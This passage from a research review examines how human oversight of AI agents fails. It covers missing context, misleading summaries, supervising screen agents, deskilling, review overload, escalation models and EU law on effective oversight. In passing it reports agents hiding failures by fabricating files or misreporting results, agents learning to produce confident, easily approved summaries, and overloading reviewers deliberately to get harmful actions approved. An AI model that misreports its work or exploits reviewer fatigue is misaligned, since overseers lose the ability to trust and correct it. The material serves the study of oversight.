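The symbol ⊇ means that the list on the left includes at least everything on the right. `report.csv` therefore keeps its link to the raw invoices no matter how the agent names or moves it. The link alone doesn't show whether the file is acceptable, because an acceptable file of totals would also have the raw invoices among its sources. The record must also show whether the agent added up the rows or copied them.

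Software, like people, has difficulty when it can't see the earlier steps. In a test without human reviewers, a software monitor recognised 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 when the researchers removed its running record of earlier events. The 80 cases were variations on 16 scripted scenarios, so the exact rates are less certain than they would be from 80 unrelated cases, but the difference is large.

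In the experiment with people, 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. Each person used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface. The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. The second interface added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a complete log in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events to a statement of the action's consequence. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the approved auditor, but not whether this broke the rules.

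| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median decision time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Linked consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

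Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the full log instead of the plain prompt, and by another 8.3 points when the interface linked the same facts to a consequence. But people took more than twice as long to decide with either of the richer interfaces as with the plain prompt, and they rated the work as much more demanding.

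The benefit of linking the facts is uncertain. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as the type of task, the reduction was 7.9 points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. (A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the model.) They also didn't preregister their analysis, meaning they didn't commit in advance to how they would test the result, and they describe it as exploratory.

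People who saw linked consequences approved fewer unsafe requests than those who saw the log, partly because they were more willing to refuse requests, including harmless ones. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from all the decisions made with each interface, was about 1.26 for the plain prompt, 1.60 for the log and 1.77 for linked consequences, so people also got better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. If the people who saw linked consequences had refused only as many harmless requests as those who saw the log, they would have approved about 27% of the unsafe ones instead of 24%.

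It's also unclear whether linking helps for the reason the researchers expected. People who saw linked consequences approved ten fewer unsafe requests than people who saw the log, and three of those ten were local violations, which a reviewer can recognise without any history. When recognising a violation depended on connecting several steps, each group approved seven of 30. These subgroups are too small to prove that linking fails in such cases, but Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a chain that passes through several files.

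Half of the requests were unsafe, a much larger share than most reviewers would see. If only ten in 1,000 were unsafe and reviewers behaved as they did with linked consequences, they would refuse seven or eight of the unsafe requests and about 140 of the harmless ones. Judging by the research on rare targets, they would probably become more reluctant to refuse anything, and so miss more of the unsafe requests. The volunteers were also enforcing restrictions that somebody else had set. A user who remembers her own instructions may need less help, though perhaps not when she is tired after dozens of prompts.

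### Faster checks, more confidence

More information can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first watched people struggle with the long record of the agent's actions. They then asked 12 people, most of them from that first study, to check finished tasks with three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with claims linked to screenshots, and a list of what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed.

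People recognised about 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written summary and 65% with the specification. The researchers used different tasks for each design, so some of the gap may come from the tasks. Several participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that he could have followed a similar process himself. An agent can choose sensible steps but carry one out badly, by reading the wrong price or ignoring half a page, and a diagram of the steps doesn't show those errors.

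The researchers then built a new interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, and linked it to the relevant parts of the record. Twelve new participants used this interface for four tasks and the original display for another four. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

| Measure | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
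| Average time when a participant found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when a participant accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, judging by the published figures. Overall accuracy was higher with the new interface only because nobody rejected a correct answer with it, whereas people did so twice with the original. With the new interface, participants who found an error did so about 40 seconds sooner, but those who missed one were more confident that the answer was right. Both differences are uncertain because the study had so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the time difference includes zero, and the one for the rise in confidence barely excludes it.

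The check marks may be partly to blame. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green check mark. Participants who trusted the marks were relying on the agent to review its own work. Many also had time to repeat the task in their own browser, which may have reduced any difference in accuracy. Some said they wouldn't do this in everyday life.

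Hossain and colleagues found that volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy better as the interface showed more information. The two interfaces drew on different sources, which may explain the apparent contradiction. Hossain and colleagues' interface displayed events that a separate monitor had recorded, and the volunteers never saw a false statement of the consequences. Real monitors make mistakes, so the next study should test whether people notice when a clear, well-supported summary is wrong, as the researchers propose. Confidence was also a poor guide in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where programmers felt almost as sure about code with a defect they had missed as about code they had fixed.

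### Watching an agent use a screen

A reviewer could avoid summaries by watching the agent work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites by clicking and typing. The websites contained dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they might not want, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised the agent in another eight, without knowing that the study was about manipulation. They watched recordings of the agent so that everyone saw the same behaviour, and they could pause the recordings, or skip them if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

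People generally avoided more of the manipulation when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. The share who avoided harmful default settings, for example, rose from 33% to 80%. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but the rates in their table improved in only ten. Four stayed at 100%, and two fell. One of those two was for forced registration, where a site demands an account that the task shouldn't require. 25% of supervisors avoided it, compared with 40% of people working alone.

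Supervisors did better partly because they were quick to stop a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They could avoid a trick this way without recognising it. But this only works when the agent does something that looks odd, and it may also stop tasks that would have turned out fine.

The researchers also describe attentional tunnelling, in which supervisors followed the agent's path and ignored the rest of the page. One participant accepted the trash bags the agent had chosen, but after looking at the website again, thought the bags might be a smaller size and wouldn't have picked them. Another hadn't seen the alternatives. Thirteen people had to guess why the agent was doing something, and eight described switching back and forth between its written plan and the live page, so they sometimes missed an action.

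Participants noticed no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Each figure comes from only 176 tasks, so chance could easily explain the gap. The interviews are better evidence of tunnelling. They also help explain why watching an agent differs from doing the task oneself. Someone shopping alone has to look at several products to choose one, while a supervisor can follow every click without comparing them.

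### Treating the plan as the work

Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work. They assigned small tasks and checked the results, often by looking at something shorter than the code. Several treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. One said he looked at the plan and objected if he disliked something, but didn't care what the agent did in between. Others skimmed the agent's summary of its changes or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

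These shortcuts are reasonable. Reading every line can take so long that there is little point in using an agent, and an agreed plan gives the reviewer something to check the result against. The researchers describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They interviewed experienced users in July and August 2025, mostly about small tasks. The interviews can't show how often a shortcut let an error through.

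But a plan records what the agent intended before it started, and agents can drift from their plans. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that developers kept the plan in view throughout a task because agents tended to lose track of the product's direction. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere in the project. As with the invoices, each decision might look sensible on its own, and a reviewer would see the conflict only by comparing the two, though in this case nobody had forbidden anything.

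An agent's report after the work can be wrong too. When one participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study ordered food, the agent's log listed three items in the basket. There were only two, but he believed the log. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files or using a different source when the right one was unavailable. A reviewer who compares the agent's plan with its summary might find that they match, since both come from the agent, so she would have to check the basket itself to discover the missing item.

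Mitchell and colleagues also warn that training could make this worse. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign that an agent did well, and train it to earn more of them. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, agents may learn to produce plans and summaries of that kind, even if nobody intends it. The warning isn't based on new data, but it is a reason for organisations not to measure quality by approval rates when they train agents, as well as when they assess reviewers.

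### Losing the skill to judge

A reviewer can sometimes restore missing context easily, by opening a file or asking a colleague, but losing the skill to interpret it is a more lasting problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who oversee AI systems may eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge the outputs. Bainbridge feared the same for plant operators who no longer ran the process by hand. This is plausible because people keep many skills only by using them, but there is much less direct evidence for it than for the problems that arise in a single session.

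The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot suspicious growths. It compares examinations that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 10.5).

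A drop of that size would matter to patients, but the study can't establish that using AI caused it. It was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the system. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers couldn't account for, or the doctors may have been busier.

Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill they have practised for years. They might instead have got used to the AI pointing out growths, and searched less actively when it was switched off. Some practice without the AI might quickly reverse that change of habit. The study measured how well doctors found growths unaided, not how well they judged the AI's suggestions. A doctor who finds fewer growths alone would probably also notice fewer of those the AI misses, but that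 needs a separate test.

Some people argue that these worries are exaggerated because users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Reviewing is also a form of practice, so a programmer who reads an agent's code carefully every day may keep more of her skill than one who only checks whether the tests pass. It is also debatable which skills she needs. She might review well without remembering a language's exact syntax, but probably not without understanding how its programs fail.

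Other reviewers never had the skill. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he had released a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted he was no judge of Go. Another said he usually had to trust the agent when it used a software library he didn't know. Such knowledge probably matters for review, since advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners did in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. An organisation that gives agents the simple tasks on which junior programmers used to learn may therefore save time now but have few people who can check the agents' work some years later.

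## What happens when there is more to review than time to review it?

A skilled reviewer with every relevant fact on her screen can still check only so many items in a day. If each item takes two minutes, 240 of them fill eight hours. Suppose her company's AI agents start producing 480 a day. If she keeps spending two minutes on each, 1,200 items, or five days' work, will be waiting by the end of a five-day week. She could instead spend one minute on each, or the company could let half of them through without review. Unless the company hires more reviewers or sends her fewer items, some items will be reviewed late, less carefully or not at all.

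Giving reviewers more context also reduces the number of decisions they can review. At the median speeds in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a reviewer could get through about 1,770 decisions in an eight-hour day with a plain prompt, but about 750 with a full log. A company that adds the log without adding reviewers may therefore end up with a backlog.

### Queues grow before the day is full

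Long delays begin well before a reviewer's time is full, because requests don't arrive evenly. Suppose ten requests arrive together and add 20 minutes of work. If new requests normally take up 80% of her time, she has one spare minute in every five and needs 100 minutes to catch up. At 95%, she has one spare minute in every twenty and needs 400 minutes, which is most of a working day.

The standard queueing formula for a single reviewer is

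average wait = s × u / (1 − u)

where s is the average time per review and u is the share of her time that incoming work takes up. It assumes that requests arrive at random moments, that most reviews are short but a few are long, and that unfinished work carries over to the next day.

| Requests per day | Share of her time | Average wait before a two-minute review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 2 minutes |
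| 192 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 216 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 228 | 95% | 38 minutes |
| 240 | 100% | Keeps growing |

When requests rise from 192 to 228, the work increases by 19% and the wait becomes almost five times as long. These figures depend on how much review times and arrivals are assumed to vary. If every review took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long. If requests also arrived at perfectly regular intervals, no queue would form until there were more than 240 requests. Agents may make arrivals less regular, since several can finish at once.

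A reviewer who is idle for a tenth of the day has spare time that keeps the queue short, so the queue will grow if a manager fills that time with more work. A long queue can also make her less attentive if the people waiting press her to hurry.

### A company that tripled its code changes

Software teams provide the best field evidence on overloaded reviewers because they record who reviewed what. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review and approve before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a business software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

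The developers reached that goal after ten months, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | Later |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
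| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests tripled. The number without any human review grew to roughly nine times its earlier level. The number with a written human comment grew to about 1.7 times its earlier level, only about as fast as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

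A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and had nothing to add, or an automated reviewer may already have made the obvious comments. But reviewers seem unlikely to have read twice as many changes, which were also larger on average, with the same care.

The company had delays too. In 2025, the time within which 90% of merged changes were finished rose to about 66 hours, then fell again in 2026. But for changes that received a written human comment, the same measure was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked near 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass careful human review, not by reviewing faster.

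### Did the software get worse?

The available measures do not show that quality dropped. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. Developers who had just merged AI-authored code were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop.

They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, which understates the drop, because the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%. But the drop isn't evidence of harm, since reviewers may have rejected more bad changes, or developers may have abandoned more experiments that AI had made easy to try.

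The researchers estimate that AI use at April 2026 levels raised bug fixes per developer to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They didn't have the company's records of reported bugs, so they can't tell whether developers were fixing old defects or new ones.

The revert rate may have held steady because the skipped reviews would rarely have caught anything serious, because automated reviewers caught the same defects, or because nobody has found the defects yet. A revert requires someone to notice the problem, so the revert rate wouldn't reflect a security hole that stays hidden for a year. The study's data don't show which explanation is right, and they come from one company with unusually generous AI budgets.

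Human review may not be declining everywhere. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by humans.

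However, that trend depends on what counts as a review. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent for it. The figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

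*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author, and this barely changed over time. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", whose work shows the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low before agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference between them and everyone else.

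### What reviewers report

Reviewers themselves describe more strain. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. They asked people with enough experience how their current reviewing compared with their reviewing before colleagues wrote code with AI.

| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | Yes | No, or the opposite |
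|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Pull requests are too large more often | 60% | 13% |
| My review is less thorough than I wanted more often | 47% | 19% |
| Code review drains me more mentally | 56% | 24% |
| I have less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |

The remaining respondents were neutral. The researchers divided the questions among respondents, so most of these questions received only about 240 to 320 answers. About 9% of the people they contacted took part, and those who were struggling may have been more likely to do so. The answers also relied on respondents' memories of what reviewing used to be like.

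Some of the answers were positive. For example, 31% said that authors now left their comments unaddressed less often than before, while 24% said this happened more often. The interviewees had complained about unaddressed comments, but the researchers had mostly chosen them because they did a lot of reviewing. Overload may therefore be concentrated among the people who review most.

Respondents who used AI to help with reviews reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest reviewers have the most reason to try it. Yet 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Both results could be true if AI saves time on each review but colleagues also use it to submit changes even faster.

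This survey, which relies on people's memories, and the study by He and colleagues, which uses records, both point to shallower review. Neither counts the defects that reviewers missed, and how drained people feel is not a reliable measure of how much they catch.

### Who does the extra work?

AI can reduce the total work on a task and still overwhelm the person who checks it. *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Tate and Yang, describes this problem in office work, based on an industry panel. The person who wrote a report used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%. Now someone without expertise can generate a plausible 50-page report in half an hour, and the expert who reviews it may do more than 80% of the work. These figures are the panel's impressions, not measurements.

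Suppose a report takes 60 minutes to write and 15 to review. A team of four writers and one reviewer can finish 32 in an eight-hour day. With AI, writing takes eight minutes and review takes 32, so the total work per report falls from 75 minutes to 40. But if nobody changes jobs, the writers can produce 240 reports a day and the reviewer can check only 15, fewer than half as many as before. To benefit fully, the team would need one writer and four reviewers, who could finish 60 a day.

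The writers have little reason to make that change themselves. Each report saves its writer 52 minutes but adds 17 minutes to the reviewer's work. If managers count reports written, or merged pull requests per engineer, their figures don't include the reviewer's extra time.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code review experience in 31 countries. Since AI-authored pull requests became common in their projects, 77.8% had seen the number they needed to review increase. The researchers use "reviewability debt" to mean the work that falls on a reviewer when generated code arrives without a clear reason, proper checks or a person who takes responsibility for it. One respondent said, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output".

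Many reviewers try to shift work back to the people who submit changes. About two-thirds (66.5%) want an AI-authored change to pass its tests before they start reviewing it, and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Nearly as many as require passing tests (64.9%) are likely to postpone or skip a change with a vague, AI-generated description, and 51% are likely to do so if the change is very large and its author hasn't divided it up. These rules protect reviewers' time, but they can delay an urgent, correct change because its description is vague.

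Reviewers also ask for more explanation of AI-written code. When tests pass, 52.3% would probably accept a person's reorganisation of existing code without further explanation, compared with 19.7% for an AI's. The true gap may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation. The researchers recruited some respondents from projects known to receive code from agents, so the 77.8% figure is not an estimate for all programmers.

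### Can sending more to a reviewer make a system less safe?

So far, review has seemed to help less per action when there is too much of it. The total benefit could also fall, so that a reviewer who sees more actions stops fewer dangerous ones.

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a day, ten of which are dangerous, and a filter ranks all 200 by risk. The top 50 include eight of the dangerous actions. If a reviewer sees only those 50 and catches 90% of the dangerous ones, she stops 7.2 on average, and the two dangerous actions outside the top 50 run without review. If she has to review all 200 and her detection rate drops to 30%, she stops only three on average.

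The number of dangerous actions she stops is the number she sees multiplied by her detection rate. Sending her all 200 actions raises the number she sees from eight to ten, so it helps only if her detection rate stays above 72%. The result also depends on how many dangerous actions the filter includes in its top 50. If it included only three, she would stop 2.7 of them, and sending everything would be slightly better.

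The drop from 90% to 30% is invented. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, replaces it with a formula for the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action:

r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

Here ℓ is the number of actions she has reviewed so far and C is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she catches every danger in the first 25 reviews. Her chance of catching a danger then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and stays there.

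The formula gives these averages for the invented case, with a capacity of 25 and the actions in random order. The table also assumes that the top 25 actions include six of the dangerous ones and the top 100 include nine.

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Average detection rate | Dangerous actions caught | Caught if the filter chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
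| 25 | 6 | 100% | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 8 | 87% | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 9 | 56% | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 10 | 38% | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Safety peaks at 50 escalated actions, well below full escalation. The last column has no peak because its filter is useless, so every additional review gives the reviewer another chance to catch something. Reviewer fatigue alone therefore doesn't make more escalation harmful. The filter must also be good enough that most of the additional actions are harmless.

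The order of the actions also matters. If the reviewer received all 200 with the most suspicious first, she would catch about 7.9 dangerous actions, compared with 7.5 if she stopped after the first 50. She would see most of the dangerous actions while she was fresh, and the later reviews could only add to the total. This might work for code changes or security alerts, which someone can sort before the review starts. It doesn't work for approval prompts, because an agent asks for permission as it reaches each step. It may also fail if seeing 200 items waiting makes the reviewer hurry from the start.

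### A curve that nobody has measured

Turan ran the model at three levels of reviewer capacity on 125 possible actions by a coding agent, ranked by an AI model's risk scores.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
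| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even with a capacity of ten, the safest policy is to send the reviewer about 80 of the 125 actions, because an exhausted reviewer in the model still catches one dangerous action in five, while nobody checks the actions that run automatically. The order of the actions also affects these figures. Under the formula, about 61%, 51% and 35% of the dangerous actions would get through at full escalation if they were spread evenly. The table's figures are higher, which suggests that many of the dangerous actions came late in the sequence.

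The safest rates are not advice for ordinary use, because Turan deliberately chose difficult cases. About two-thirds of them counted as dangerous, compared with perhaps one in a hundred or fewer in normal work. Which ones were dangerous is also debatable, since the labels are one person's judgments. When three AI models playing different kinds of reviewer labelled the same actions, a pragmatic one labelled 87 safe and a cautious one only 45.

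The most important limitation is that Turan assumed the decline rather than fitting it to data from people. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study with real reviewers. The peak below full escalation follows from that assumption and the filter's ranking. In a separate calculation without fatigue, in which missing the worst actions was penalized 50 times as heavily as a needless escalation, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty.

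The model assumes that a fresh reviewer catches every error. This is far too optimistic, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The model also leaves out breaks and the fact that some items tire reviewers more than others. Anthropic's experiment can't show how the share of errors caught changes with workload, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. To measure that, researchers would have to assign people different workloads at random and count how many planted errors they caught.

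Turan credits the main ideas to earlier work on "learning to defer", in which software learns which cases to decide and which to hand to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) presents DeCCaF, a method that limits how many cases each expert receives and accounts for some errors being more serious than others. The paper tests it on a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. According to Turan, DeCCaF assumes that an expert's error rate stays the same no matter how many cases she has seen.

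*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how human performance declines with workload. Its system, FALCON, outperformed earlier methods that treated performance as constant. The researchers compared their performance curves with clinical data, but their main tests used simulated people and assumed that every task tired them equally. These results show that such a system can account for fatigue if it is given the right curve, which usually won't be available.

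If a heavy workload does make reviewers miss more, someone could also overload them deliberately to get a harmful action approved.

Both the invented case and Turan's model have only one reviewer. If four people split the 200 actions in the invented case, each would review 50. At a detection rate of 90%, they would stop nine of the ten dangerous actions, compared with 7.2 when one person reviews the top 50. With the costs from the earlier inspection example, the 150 extra reviews would cost $450 in staff time and avoid an expected $18,000 in losses. A company with an overloaded reviewer should therefore work out what more reviewers would cost before it decides to escalate less.

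## When does a human approval count as oversight?

Hiring enough reviewers gives each of them time to read the items they approve, but it doesn't ensure that they do. A reviewer who approves an item unread can leave the same record as one who studied it for ten minutes. Courts, regulators and people who lose a benefit or an insurance payment because of an approval need some way to tell whether the reviewer read the item.

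### Four conditions for effective review

Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions. She needs the causal power to make a real difference to the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. She needs the self-control to choose an action and carry it out, which includes keeping her attention on the work. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

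Sterz and colleagues link exhaustion, automation bias, time pressure and conflicting roles to these conditions themselves. Their definitions can be extended to the other ways in which review fails:

| Problem | Condition it mainly undermines | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue and mind-wandering | Self-control | The reviewer can't keep her attention on the items |
| Habituation | Self-control | She answers before she has considered the item |
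| Rare errors | Epistemic access | She stops looking early or dismisses what she sees |
| Automation bias | Epistemic access | She uses the recommendation in place of evidence |
| Alert saturation | Epistemic access | False alerts hide the true ones |
| Context collapse | Epistemic access | The facts that matter aren't in front of her |
| Missing or lost skill | Epistemic access | She sees the facts but can't interpret them |
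| Complacency | Fitting intentions | She has stopped trying to check |
| Targets that reward speed | Fitting intentions | She is trying to finish, not to find errors |
| Too little time | Epistemic access, sometimes causal power | She can't read the item, or can't act before it takes effect |
| A ban on overrides | Causal power | She can't change the outcome |

Some of these entries are debatable, since complacency, for example, could also be a failure of self-control. But about half of the problems mainly affect what the reviewer knows, which is the hardest condition for an outsider to check. An outsider can learn from a job description whether she has the authority to reject a decision, but can tell only from her performance whether she understood it.

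Reviewers can also have formal authority to override a system but little practical ability or incentive to use it. The EDPS describes a Polish system that, between 2014 and 2019, sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Employment advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, staff could in theory have stopped a wrong notice. But performance targets rewarded them for the number of notices issued, and many processed the notices without proper review.

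A reviewer's intentions may follow her employer's even without such targets. The EDPS also describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who received recommendations from either a fair or an unfair AI system. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

The four conditions are more useful for diagnosing a failure than for certifying a reviewer. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is sufficient, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. Anyone applying the conditions must therefore decide what is enough, and will usually need to test whether reviewers notice errors before concluding that the reviewers have adequate epistemic access.

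### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for malfunctions
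- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26(2) also requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These provisions cover three of the four conditions fairly well. Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act that directly matches the fourth, fitting intentions, because the Act regulates conduct and not motives. They also point out that the list in Article 14(4) mentions the system's output but not its input, which a reviewer may need in order to recognise a wrong output. Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, since doctors trained in AI use still did worse when a chatbot gave them some wrong advice.

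Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or expressly requires anyone to test whether reviewers catch errors. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist. It generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but does not specify how well they must perform.

The word "effectively" in Article 14(1) could still support a stricter reading. Sterz and colleagues interpret it as setting a minimum level of effectiveness, with the Act's list as guidance on how to reach it. Under that interpretation, a company with a stop button, a training course and reviewers who miss nearly all errors would not comply. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of effectiveness: a person taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and performing better with the AI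 than either would alone. The Act's list covers intervention and monitoring for malfunctions, but it does not require the person and the AI together to outperform the AI alone.

Courts will eventually have to decide how effective human oversight must be, but not soon. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, according to the law firm Garrigues. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date for Annex III systems in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

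Late technical standards are one reason for the delay in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Those standards matter for human review because a provider that follows them can presume that it complies with the Act, though Sterz and colleagues warn that a court could still find the oversight ineffective. The regulation also softens the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

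### When is a decision solely automated?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

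EU data protection regulators said in 2018 guidelines that a company can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve". Human oversight must be meaningful, not a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The company should also record how and when people are involved.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score estimating how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, loan applicants would have no effective protection, because the bank wouldn't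 know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have made the final decision.

This ruling makes a reviewer's actual behaviour legally relevant. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. But agreement alone is ambiguous evidence. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That rate could reflect an accurate system, deferential officers or both.

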